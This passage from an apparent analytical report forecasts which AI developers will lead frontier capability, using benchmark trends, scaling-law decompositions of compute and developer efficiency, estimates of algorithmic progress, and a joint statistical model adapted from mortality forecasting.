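These figures overstate how often the leading developer changes, since OpenAI often replaced its own model. Only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead to a different developer. Between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, OpenAI led on 80% of days, Anthropic on 15% and Google on 5%. A forecaster who always predicted that the current leader would be in the lead three months later would have been right on 66% of dates. One who always named OpenAI would have been right on 83%, but nobody could have known that in advance, and Anthropic led throughout the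 summer of 2026.

Some of these changes may not be real. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, and Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 by the same margin. Refitting the index can also reverse the order of two models. In the edition with data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was 0.3 points ahead.

Because releases cluster, the exact date being forecast matters. By TecAdmin's dates, the November 2026 flagships all came out within ten days, so forecasts of the leader on 8 and 18 November would have concerned almost entirely different models.

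### Lags of open-weight and Chinese developers

Lags between groups of developers have been steadier than the ranking of the top developers. Bogaart and colleagues report that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by about four months between January and June 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points, which at 14 points a year would be almost seven months and seems to conflict with the four-month lag. One possible reason is that the lag is measured only when a new open model comes out, while the average gap also covers the following weeks, when the closed frontier moves ahead.

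The lag also depends on the subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best of them.

Forecasters can calculate the lag for Chinese developers from Epoch's scores by finding when the frontier first passed the level of each new Chinese record.

| Chinese record | Released | ECI | First model past that score | Lag in months |
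|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

The median lag across all twelve Chinese records from January 2025 to August 2026 was 5.3 months. The lag grew during 2025 and shrank in 2026, but part of this movement is noise. Kimi K3's 90% interval, for example, runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put it anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1 months behind. An assumed lag of about five months, give or take two or three, would have covered nearly all twelve cases. DeepSeek-R1 is the clear exception, because it appeared when reasoning models were new and OpenAI had released only a few.

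In September, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 9 points higher than Kimi K3. Chinese developers have released new models since then, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on 16 November, so the lag in December may be quite different from the lag in July.

### When a straight line is enough

Extrapolation works best for forecasting the frontier over the next six to twelve months, when there is no specific reason to expect a change of pace. Over that period, the scatter around the trend line is small, and the plausible growth rates give similar forecasts. More complex curves add little, because there is not yet enough data to distinguish between them.

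Extrapolation works less well for a single developer. It is usually safer to assume that the developer will keep its current lag and improve at the frontier's rate than to extend its own trend line. For Meta, this means forecasting a gain of 14 points a year from its latest score, instead of choosing between 7.7 and 17.

Extrapolating a trend cannot predict a change in what drives it. Ho and colleagues name two possible changes, a slowdown in the growth of training compute and AI systems that speed up AI research. They also found that a trend line drawn in September 2024 would have underestimated capabilities over the following year, because reasoning models arrived at that time.

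The published prediction intervals do not fully cover the risk that the pace of improvement changes. Epoch AI builds its interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of models around it. This accounts for errors in the scores and in the estimated slope, but assumes that the slope stays the same. If the pace had doubled on 1 July 2026, the frontier would be about 7 points above the line by the end of the year, just outside the interval, which extends 6.4 points above the line. For forecasts of two years or more, the chance of such a change matters more than the scatter. Estimating that chance requires some account of how much of the growth comes from compute and how much from better methods.

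## Scaling-law models of compute, shared algorithms and developer effects

Scaling-law models estimate how much a developer's scores would rise with more chips, which a trend line of past scores does not show. They separate the effect of training compute on a model's score from other influences. For example, the decomposition y = β · log₁₀(C) + A(t) + d + e divides the score y into the effects of training compute (β · log₁₀(C)), shared methods (A(t)), the developer's own efficiency (d) and chance (e).

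### From prediction error to benchmark scores

The first scaling laws described loss, a model's error in predicting text. A common form is

loss = h + u ÷ N^p + v ÷ D^q

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and h is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Researchers find the other constants by training models of several sizes. If a developer splits its compute sensibly between parameters and data, the law simplifies to

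loss = h + c ÷ C^g

Each tenfold increase in compute, C, then shrinks the reducible loss (loss − h) by the same proportion, so a plot of log(loss − h) against log C is a straight line.

The share of questions that a model gets wrong can't follow such a line all the way, because it can't exceed 100%. For benchmark scores, modellers therefore use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

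ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = a + β · log₁₀(C)

Here y is the score as a fraction. Solving for y gives y = σ(a + β · log₁₀(C)), the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. When few errors remain, each tenfold increase in compute again removes a roughly constant proportion of them.

Suppose the slope β is 0.789, a value estimated below, and a model scores 30%. Ten times the compute raises the score to 49%, a hundred times to 68% and a thousand times to 82%. The first two tenfold increases add 19 points each and the third adds 14, although all three add the same amount to the log-odds.

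Multiple-choice scores also need to be corrected for guessing, because a model can get some answers right by chance. If guessing yields a score g, the corrected score is (raw score − g) ÷ (1 − g). With four options per question, g is 25%, so a raw score of 48% becomes 31%.

### Model families that differ in efficiency

A line fitted to one family of models, such as the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, may not fit another, because developers use different data and methods. Most families also have too few models for a reliable fit. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, addressed this by pooling models that others had already trained.

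They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and looked for weighted averages of the scores that captured most of the differences between models. One such average, which they call general capability, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. Within a family, general capability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues concluded that all families share a few underlying abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them:

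ability = θ · log₁₀(C) + ν

Each model family has its own θ and ν. The method estimates abilities from test scores, so it can also estimate them for closed models whose compute is secret.

The equation can also express a model's ability as the compute that a reference family would need to match it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Llama 2 models gain 2 points of ability for each tenfold increase in compute, and that another developer's model scores 3 points above Llama 2 70B. Matching that model with Llama 2's methods would take 10^1.5, or about 32, times the 8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Llama 2 70B, which is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the other developer used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its methods were five times as efficient. The result would be very rough for today's best models, because it requires extrapolating Llama 2's trend far beyond the largest model in the family.

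A family needs several models before anyone can estimate both θ and ν. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced this to one model by assuming that all families share the same slopes and differ only in a constant. With s for parameters and t for training tokens, their equation is

skill = family efficiency + β₁ · log(s) + β₂ · log(t) + β₃ · log(s) · log(t)

Maia Polo and colleagues took the form of their equation from economics, where it describes how firms turn inputs into output. They fitted it to 30 model families on 12 benchmarks, with a separate equation for each skill. The skill they labelled reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depended strongly on both parameters and data. Two developers with equal compute can therefore end up with different strengths. Instruction following depended heavily on training after the main run, which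 they treated as part of a family's efficiency.

Sloth's assumption suits a joint forecast because a forecaster can estimate a new family's efficiency from its first model. But the equation requires parameter and token counts, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish for their leading models. A family's efficiency also may not carry over to the next family when the developer changes its methods, so a forecaster needs an estimate that covers several families from the same developer.

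### The 2026 "secret sauce" study

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson estimated such developer effects for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models, and none are reasoning models. The benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with scores corrected for guessing. Their regression is

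ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β · log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect represents the methods that all developers have by a given date, and takes one value for each of three periods. The developer effect is the "secret sauce", a lasting advantage over small developers with the same compute. The model effect is whatever remains, including luck, specialisation and changes in a developer's methods over time.

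Mertens and colleagues divided the variation in log-odds among these factors. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation. Developer effects and shared progress together explain about 21%, with developer effects making up most of that, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%.

Shared progress explains only 3% to 10% of the variation between models in any of the samples. Methods may still be improving quickly, because an improvement that lifts every model released in the same period can't explain why those models differ from one another.

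Any of the effects can be converted into a compute factor, the multiple of compute that would raise the score equally:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ β)

The estimated slope β is 0.789. The effect of the last period relative to the first is 0.692, so shared progress between them was equivalent to using 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789), or 7.5, times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is a gain of about 3.5 times per year. However, the middle period's effect, 0.702, is slightly larger than the last period's. The regression therefore shows no shared progress after the middle period, which ended in June 2024, and these data alone give forecasters little basis for assuming that the yearly gain will continue.

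### Developer effects

The same conversion gives each developer's efficiency relative to small developers. Microsoft's effect of 1.407 becomes a factor of 10^(1.407 ÷ 0.789), or about 60. The intervals below use the published standard errors but leave out the error in the slope.

| Developer | Effect, log-odds | Standard error | Compute factor | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 | 40–90 |
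| SpaceXAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.4–480 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.4–290 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 | 0.4–210 |
| Alibaba | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 | 3–18 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 | 2–16 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 | 1–18 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2 | 0.8–7 |

These estimates are too uncertain to rank OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference between them is equivalent to 1.2 times the compute, while each interval spans a factor of several hundred. Part of that error probably affects both developers equally, since both train much larger models than the small developers used as the baseline. If their models use 3,000 times as much compute, changing the slope by one standard error (0.192) would shift both effects by about 0.67. So the difference is more certain than the two intervals suggest, but it also depends on outsiders' guesses about the two companies' compute.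 If those guesses were 21% too high for Anthropic and right for OpenAI, the two developers' estimated effects would be equal.

Microsoft's lead is statistically clear but hard to interpret. Its Phi models are small and were trained largely on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that counts of training compute usually omit the larger model that produced such data. The same happens with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The factor of 60 may therefore partly reflect compute that somebody else used, and it is weak evidence of whether Microsoft could build a frontier model with little compute.

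Models from the same developer also vary widely in compute efficiency. Among the major developers, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need about 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If the variation is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of 4.3. A single very good or bad model is therefore weak evidence about the developer's next one.

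### How much of the frontier's progress came from compute

Mertens and colleagues claim that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They base this on a comparison of the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best in the last, GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. That is an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. They assumed that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, roughly 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. On that assumption, the extra compute alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9, more than the actual increase.

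The GPT-4.5 figure, an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, is probably far too high. It is about eight times the largest estimate Epoch AI had published for any model by September 2025. Even the top of Epoch's range for GPT-4.5's cluster, 100,000 H100s running for 165 days, gives only 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation.

Another check gives a still lower estimate of GPT-4.5's pre-training compute (the compute used to learn from text), about 10²⁶ FLOP. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts it at ten times GPT-4's. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a hundredfold increase per generation would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ FLOP, which implies about 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The next table recalculates the decomposition with these lower figures, keeping the other estimates unchanged.

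| Contribution, log-odds | GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (published) | At 5 × 10²⁶ | At 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effects | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Model effects | −1.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Total, with rounding | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The published model effect of −1.3 would make GPT-4.5 more than 40 times less efficient, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. A simpler explanation is that the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is too high, which also fits tmychow's finding that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the trend in Meta's Llama 3 models predicts.

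The choice of starting model matters even more. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the sample for that period, but GPT-4 was already out and well ahead of it. Much of the measured growth in compute is therefore the gap between an open model and the frontier. For a tenfold increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the regression attributes about 0.8 to compute and about 0.7 to shared progress.

The slope is uncertain at high compute. Among the 61 major-developer models with above-median compute, it falls from 0.789 to 0.467. With that slope and GPT-4.5 capped at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute contributes only 1.3 of the 2.5. Shared progress in the same group becomes 10^(0.799 ÷ 0.467), or about 51 times, compared with 7.5 times in the full sample. The lower slope may be partly an artefact, because random errors in the compute estimates flatten a fitted line and are probably largest for big closed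 models.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, which makes DeepSeek V3 the best model in the last period. Compute then contributes 1.5 to a total change of 1.8, calculated from the two models' scores (the study's table lists 2.5). But their compute figure for DeepSeek V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, appears to count all 671 billion of its parameters. Counting only the 37 billion used for each token gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and lowers compute's contribution to about 0.5. The overcount would also make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is.

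Compute still explains more of the variation between models than any other measured factor. But the evidence doesn't support a share of 80–90% at the frontier, and it comes from non-reasoning models, which no longer lead. The study left out ten reasoning models, including o1, for lack of data on the compute they use while answering. Adding them made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

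### Estimating algorithmic progress from Llama families

Ho and colleagues used a simpler equation on the capability scale behind the ECI:

capability = k · ln(F) + b

F is training compute and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Compute and methods improved together, so a regression can't easily separate their effects. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated the slope k within families whose models share the same methods but differ in size. Only three families, all from Meta, had enough data, with four models each. The slopes were 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168.

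With that slope, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units. This is about 9 ECI points, close to the 10 points assumed in earlier examples. The Llama 3.1 slope gives under 7 points and the Llama 2 slope gives 11.

The rate of algorithmic progress follows from how fast b rises among frontier models. It rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. Across the three families, this factor ranges from 1 to 50. Other ways of estimating the slope give different results.

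| Basis of the estimate | Slope k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10 |
| Llama family | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10 |
| Llama 3.1 family | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50 |
| All models with a compute estimate | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5 |
| Regression on compute and release date | Not given | 20× | 7–40 |

A lower slope implies faster algorithmic progress, because any improvement not explained by compute counts as algorithmic progress. The slope estimated from all models is probably too high, since newer models use both more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues distrusted the unusually low slope for Llama 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it.

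The central estimate implies a fairly even split between better methods and compute. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods account for about 0.30 of that. Compute would have to grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year to supply the remaining 0.25. Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives nearly the same split. It attributes 55% of progress to software, which improves by a factor of 6.3 a year, and the rest to compute, which grows by a factor of 4.5.

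### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Several estimates of algorithmic progress cluster around a threefold or fourfold gain per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a guess of about fourfold per year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the threefold per year in *The Price of Progress* (2025). These estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, not of training them. It derives its estimate from price falls among open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

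Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, guesses that algorithmic progress is 10 times a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He also describes an objection to his 2024 estimate of about 3 times a year, which assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. Researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Estimates of shared progress therefore depend on how well a model accounts for differences between developers.

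Estimated rates of algorithmic progress are much higher when researchers measure how much less compute later models need to match an earlier one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds gains of about 16 to 60 times a year. It fits a line through models that each reached a given capability with less compute than any model before them. A reply to the paper objects that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drive the result, because their developers made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. This is a fair criticism of using the estimate as a general rate. Forecasts of the frontier need the slower rate, but the faster one is needed to forecast how little compute a follower could use to match an inefficient leader.

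Much of the measured progress may also come from better data rather than new algorithms. Epoch AI notes that developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and synthetic data, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Data that a developer buys or makes can stay private longer than a published algorithm, so some progress that looks shared may belong in the developer effect.

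Some methods also help more at larger scale. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These runs are tiny, and applying the result to modern models means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, though, such a method raises the slope k, and developers with more compute gain more from it. With four times a rival's compute, a developer leads by 0.23 units when k is 0.168 and by 0.28 when k is 0.20. So even when both developers have the method, it widens the lead by 0.05 units, or about a month of progress.

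### What a compute advantage is worth in months

Dividing the gain from extra compute by the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year converts it into time. If one developer trains with R times the compute of another and everything else is equal, its lead is

lead in months = 12 × k × ln(R) ÷ 0.55

| Ratio of training compute | k = 0.12 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 0.8 months | 1.1 months | 1.3 months |
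| 2 | 1.8 months | 2.5 months | 3.0 months |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 5.1 months | 6.0 months |
| 10 | 6.0 months | 8.4 months | 10.0 months |

Epoch AI estimates that spending grows by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. If training compute grows as fast as spending, Anthropic gains 0.168 × ln(4/3), or about 0.05 units, on OpenAI each year, which is about one month of lead. With a slope of 0.12 instead of the central 0.168, the yearly gain is about three weeks, and with 0.20 it is just over five weeks. After three years at these rates, the central slope gives a total gain of 3.2 months.

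OpenAI had an estimated 1.46 times Anthropic's compute capacity at the end of 2025. If training compute was in the same proportion, OpenAI started with a 1.4-month advantage, and Anthropic would need about 16 months at these growth rates to eliminate it.

Chance matters more over one generation of models. Mertens and colleagues found model-to-model variation with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 4.3 in compute, or about five months by the same formula. The figure comes from a different benchmark and mostly smaller models, so it is only a rough guide. Still, the difference between rates of 4 and 3 times a year would be hard to see in the next release and would become visible only over several generations.

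### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

The conversion assumes that a developer with more training compute uses it mainly to train a larger model on more text, as was done for the Llama families. Leading developers now put much more effort into post-training, the stage that follows this training on text. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to how well it did.

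GPT-5 is the clearest case. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. A forecaster using compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5, but it scores 2.65 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. Even if the two had used equal compute, the difference of 0.56 would imply a 28-fold gain in efficiency in about five months.

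A comparison between developers gives a similar result. Ho and colleagues report that GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute and came out a month later. With k at 0.168, Grok 4's extra compute should have put it 0.27 units, or six months of progress, ahead of GPT-5, but it scored 0.14 units lower. OpenAI's other advantages were therefore worth about 0.41 units, or nine months of progress, though this estimate also includes any luck with the two models.

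Reasoning models brought a one-off gain of the same kind. On some benchmarks it was as large as the gain from the Transformer, according to a summary of earlier work in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI estimates that on science and mathematics tests it was equivalent to roughly ten times the compute. The weaker link between compute and capability lasted into 2026. That February, Anson Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

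Reinforcement learning may eventually have its own scaling law, in which case forecasters could add its compute to F or give it a separate slope. Nobody outside the developers can estimate that slope yet, because public data on post-training compute are too scarce. In 2025 experiments cited by Epoch AI, better reinforcement-learning methods changed the slope, so an estimate from one generation may not hold for the next.

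Inference compute, the operations a model performs while answering, also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A model can score higher with no extra training if it gets more attempts or more time to reason. If it solves a problem 20% of the time and a checker can recognise a correct answer, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Maia Polo and colleagues used this relation to predict how models' mathematics scores rise with repeated attempts. Two developers' scores are therefore comparable only if the tests allowed similar amounts of inference. In a scaling law that includes only training compute, a difference in inference appears as a difference in efficiency.

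A fuller equation would be

capability = k · ln(F) + r · ln(I) + b

where I is the inference compute per task and r is its slope. If r were half of k, four times the inference would be worth as much as twice the training compute, or two and a half months of lead. That value of r is only an illustration, since developers rarely disclose how much inference compute a benchmark run used. Until they do, a joint forecast should use the range of k from 0.12 to 0.20 for differences in training compute and allow for large developer effects, which may change from one generation of models to the next.

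## Combining the parts into one joint forecast

A joint forecast gives a probability to each combination of scores the developers might reach on the same date, such as Anthropic at 180 and Google DeepMind at 174. The frontier, the gap between any two developers and each developer's chance of leading are all calculated from these combinations and their probabilities, so they are consistent with one another, which separate forecasts may not be.

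A search found no published model that jointly forecasts several named AI developers. Most published forecasts treat the frontier as a single quantity. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used release dates to predict how leading models would score as a group. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model predicted when AI would become so useful for coding that the leading company, whichever company that was, would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. The review by Sarma and colleagues covers surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models and trend extrapolation, but has no category for forecasts of several developers at once.

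The regression by Mertens and colleagues is the closest published work to a joint forecast, because it separates shared progress, developer effects and chance. However, it explains past scores rather than predicting future ones, and it gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period. Forecasters most need to know whether those effects change over time, but Mertens and colleagues had too few models from each company to test this.

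The model below is therefore an illustration assembled from standard statistical methods. Its numbers are assumptions unless the text gives a source for them.

### The model in five steps

1. Draw the common path. All developers share a level M, which grows by G points in a year:

   M(t + 1) = M(t) + G

   G has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 4.

2. Draw each developer's deviation. Dᵢ is developer i's distance above or below the common path:

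   Dᵢ(t + 1) = Dᵢ(t) + rᵢ + uᵢ

Here rᵢ is the best estimate of how much faster or slower the developer grows than the others. The error uᵢ has a standard deviation of 3 and covers both mistakes in rᵢ and new surprises.

3. Add noise for each release. A released model scores

   y = M + Dᵢ + e

   where e has a standard deviation of 1.5 and covers a lucky or unlucky training run as well as measurement error.

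4. Apply release dates. A developer's score on the forecast date is the best score among the models it has released by then.

5. Repeat the draws, perhaps 10,000 times. The highest score in each draw is the frontier, and the share of draws in which a developer has that score is its probability of leading.

The first two steps use forecasts of computing power. The forecaster draws a total for the world's chips, divides it into shares that add up to one, and converts each developer's training compute into points using the slope from the Llama families, about 9 ECI points for a tenfold increase. If the world's stock doubles in a year when the forecaster expected it to grow 2.5 times, and training compute falls short in proportion, every developer scores 0.9 points lower than expected. Differences in compute growth between developers go into rᵢ. If training compute grows 4 times a year at Anthropic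 and 3 times at OpenAI, Anthropic gains 1.2 points a year relative to OpenAI.

Chip supply can therefore account for only a small part of the 4-point uncertainty in common growth, so most of it must come from shared methods. The arrival of reasoning models raised the frontier's pace by 8 points a year, or two standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, an increase that large would occur about once in 44 years, but one occurred within four years of data, so the forecast needs to treat sudden breaks separately.

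### Pooling the developers' trends

The estimate of rᵢ has to come from a handful of releases. A forecaster could trust each developer's own trend completely, or ignore it and give everyone the average. Partial pooling is a compromise that weights the two by their reliability:

weight on own trend = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

The spread is the standard deviation of true growth rates between developers, and the error is the standard error of this developer's estimate. Suppose a developer's own trend is 20 points a year with a standard error of 4, the average is 14, and the spread is 3. The weight is 9 ÷ (9 + 16) = 9/25, or 36%, and the pooled trend is

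0.36 × 20 + 0.64 × 14 = 16.2 points a year

Pooling gives an rᵢ of 2.2 and reduces the standard error from 4 to 2.4. The model's 3-point developer error therefore also covers new surprises of about 1.8 points.

When true rates vary little and estimates are noisy, most extreme estimates are partly due to luck, so the method moves high estimates down. *Probabilistic Mortality Forecasting with Varying Age-Specific Survival Improvements* (2013) describes how the UN Population Division applies the same idea to life expectancy, using a hierarchical model that combines each country's data with information from all countries.

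For Meta, pooling reduces the effect of including Llama 4 Maverick from more than 9 points a year to 2. Before pooling, Meta's trend is 17.0 points a year with that model and 7.7 without it. The interval for the higher figure implies a standard error of about 2.7, which gives a pooled value of 15.6. The lower figure comes from three models released within four months. If scores scatter by 2 points, its standard error is about 12, so it gets a weight of 6% and the pooled value is 13.6.

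Pooling can't correct a rate whose standard error is understated. DeepSeek's trend of 9.7 points a year has a standard error of about 0.9, so pooling raises it only to 10.1. But DeepSeek's rapid gains in mid-2026 suggest that the real uncertainty is larger than a straight-line fit implies.

The spread is also hard to estimate. The eight developers' growth rates calculated earlier have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, but errors in the individual rates produce most of that variation. Subtracting those errors leaves a true spread of about 1 to 2 points, depending on how much weight the calculation gives the most precise rates. The next table applies different spreads to the developer whose own trend is 20.

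| Spread between developers | Weight on own trend | Pooled trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14.4 |
| 2 | 20% | 15.2 |
| 3 | 36% | 16.2 |
| 6 | 69% | 18.2 |

The data favour the upper rows, which supports the earlier advice to use the frontier's rate for most developers.

### Shared and separate errors over one year

Independent errors combine by adding their squares. After one year the error in a developer's level has a standard deviation of

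√(4² + 3² + 1.5²) = 5.2 points

Common growth cancels out of the gap between two developers, so only the developer and release errors remain, once for each developer:

√(2 × (3² + 1.5²)) = 4.7 points

A forecaster who wrongly treated all errors as independent would give the gap an error of √2 × 5.2, or 7.4 points.

This affects the probability of leading. If one developer is 2 points ahead and the forecast growth is the same for both, its chance of still being ahead in a year is Φ(2 ÷ 4.7) = 0.66, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under independence, the chance is Φ(2 ÷ 7.4) = 0.61. Both figures assume that the 2-point lead is free of measurement noise. If today's two scores have the same 1.5-point noise as future ones, the first probability falls from 0.66 to 0.65.

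A leading developer is much more likely to stay ahead of one rival than of all of them, so a forecaster can't use the developer's chance of beating its nearest rival as its chance of staying first. If four rivals each trail by 2 points, the leader has a 36% chance of being first after a year, or 30% if the forecaster treats the errors as independent.

The mistake distorts the forecast of the frontier more. Among five developers with equal expected scores and independent errors, the best one scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above their common expected level. The errors that differ between developers have a standard deviation of √(3² + 1.5²), or 3.4 points, so the expected frontier is 3.9 points above that level. A forecaster who treats the whole 5.2-point error as independent would put it 6.1 points above, which is too high by 2.2 points, or about two months of progress.

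Assuming independence also understates the uncertainty about the frontier. All five developers doing poorly then seems very unlikely, and the frontier's standard deviation is 3.5 points. In the joint model it is 4.6 points, because a year of slow progress on shared methods holds back all five.

### Errors shared by only some developers

Some causes, such as a chip shortage at Nvidia, affect only one group of developers. Developers also fall into groups by their test results. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compared developers' relative strengths on Arena after removing differences in overall strength and category difficulty. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models formed a different cluster. If a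 forecaster's capability index is changed to give more weight to coding, Google and Meta will probably both lose points.

The model can represent this by splitting the developer error into a group part and an individual part. Suppose the group part has a standard deviation of 2 points and the individual part 2.2, so that the combined standard deviation is still 3. The error in the gap between two developers is then 3.8 points if they belong to the same group and remains 4.7 if they don't. A developer 7 points behind has about a 3% chance of passing a leader in its own group within a year, and a 7% chance if the leader belongs to another group. A model without groups gives 7% in both cases, so it overstates the chance that one developer overtakes another in the same group.

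Other errors move rivals' forecasts in opposite directions. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, SpaceXAI's capacity fell by 46% and Anthropic's rose by 24%. If training compute changed in proportion, then by the slope used above, SpaceXAI would lose 2.5 points and Anthropic would gain 0.9, changing the gap between them by 3.4 points, or about three months. The model should therefore treat chip contracts between rivals as transfers from one to the other.

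Shared progress may also help some developers more than others. Suppose that for each point of common growth, a developer with a lot of compute gains 1.1 points and one with little compute gains 0.9. In a typical year the gap widens by 2.8 points, even if neither has any luck or private methods. Earlier evidence that some methods work better at larger scale makes this plausible, but nobody has measured these sensitivities for today's leading developers.

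The five steps leave out how developers react to one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calculates how much of its compute each of several identical laboratories would give to research if a head start improved its odds of winning a large prize. The share is 11% with two laboratories, 50% with three and 95% with four or five. These percentages are not forecasts, because the calculation was set up to give 50% for three laboratories and real developers are not identical. But if competition has even a fraction of this effect, one developer's exit would slow the others, and a forecaster should lower their growth rates.

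### Coherent forecasts and catch-up

Under the five steps, a developer that grows 2 points a year faster than another pulls 20 points ahead in a decade. Demographers had the same problem with death rates. Extending each country's trend separately can make forecasts for similar countries increasingly diverge, even though their death rates have been observed to converge. *Mortality and life expectancy forecasting for a group of populations* (2016) gives this as the reason for forecasting the countries together.

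Li and Lee proposed a solution in 2005. Their model describes the logarithm of the death rate at each age as

average for the country + common trend + the country's own deviation + noise

*Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data* (2025) describes how to estimate the model in three steps. The demographer first calculates average death rates by age for each country, then fits a common trend to all countries combined, and finally fits each country's deviation from that trend. Countries can diverge for a while, but the forecast deviations level off in the long run.

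Demographers call such forecasts coherent. *Clustering country-level all-cause mortality data* (2025) defines forecasts as coherent when the ratio between two countries' predicted death rates becomes constant, even if the rates differ. A constant ratio is a constant gap on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a constant number of points on the ECI.

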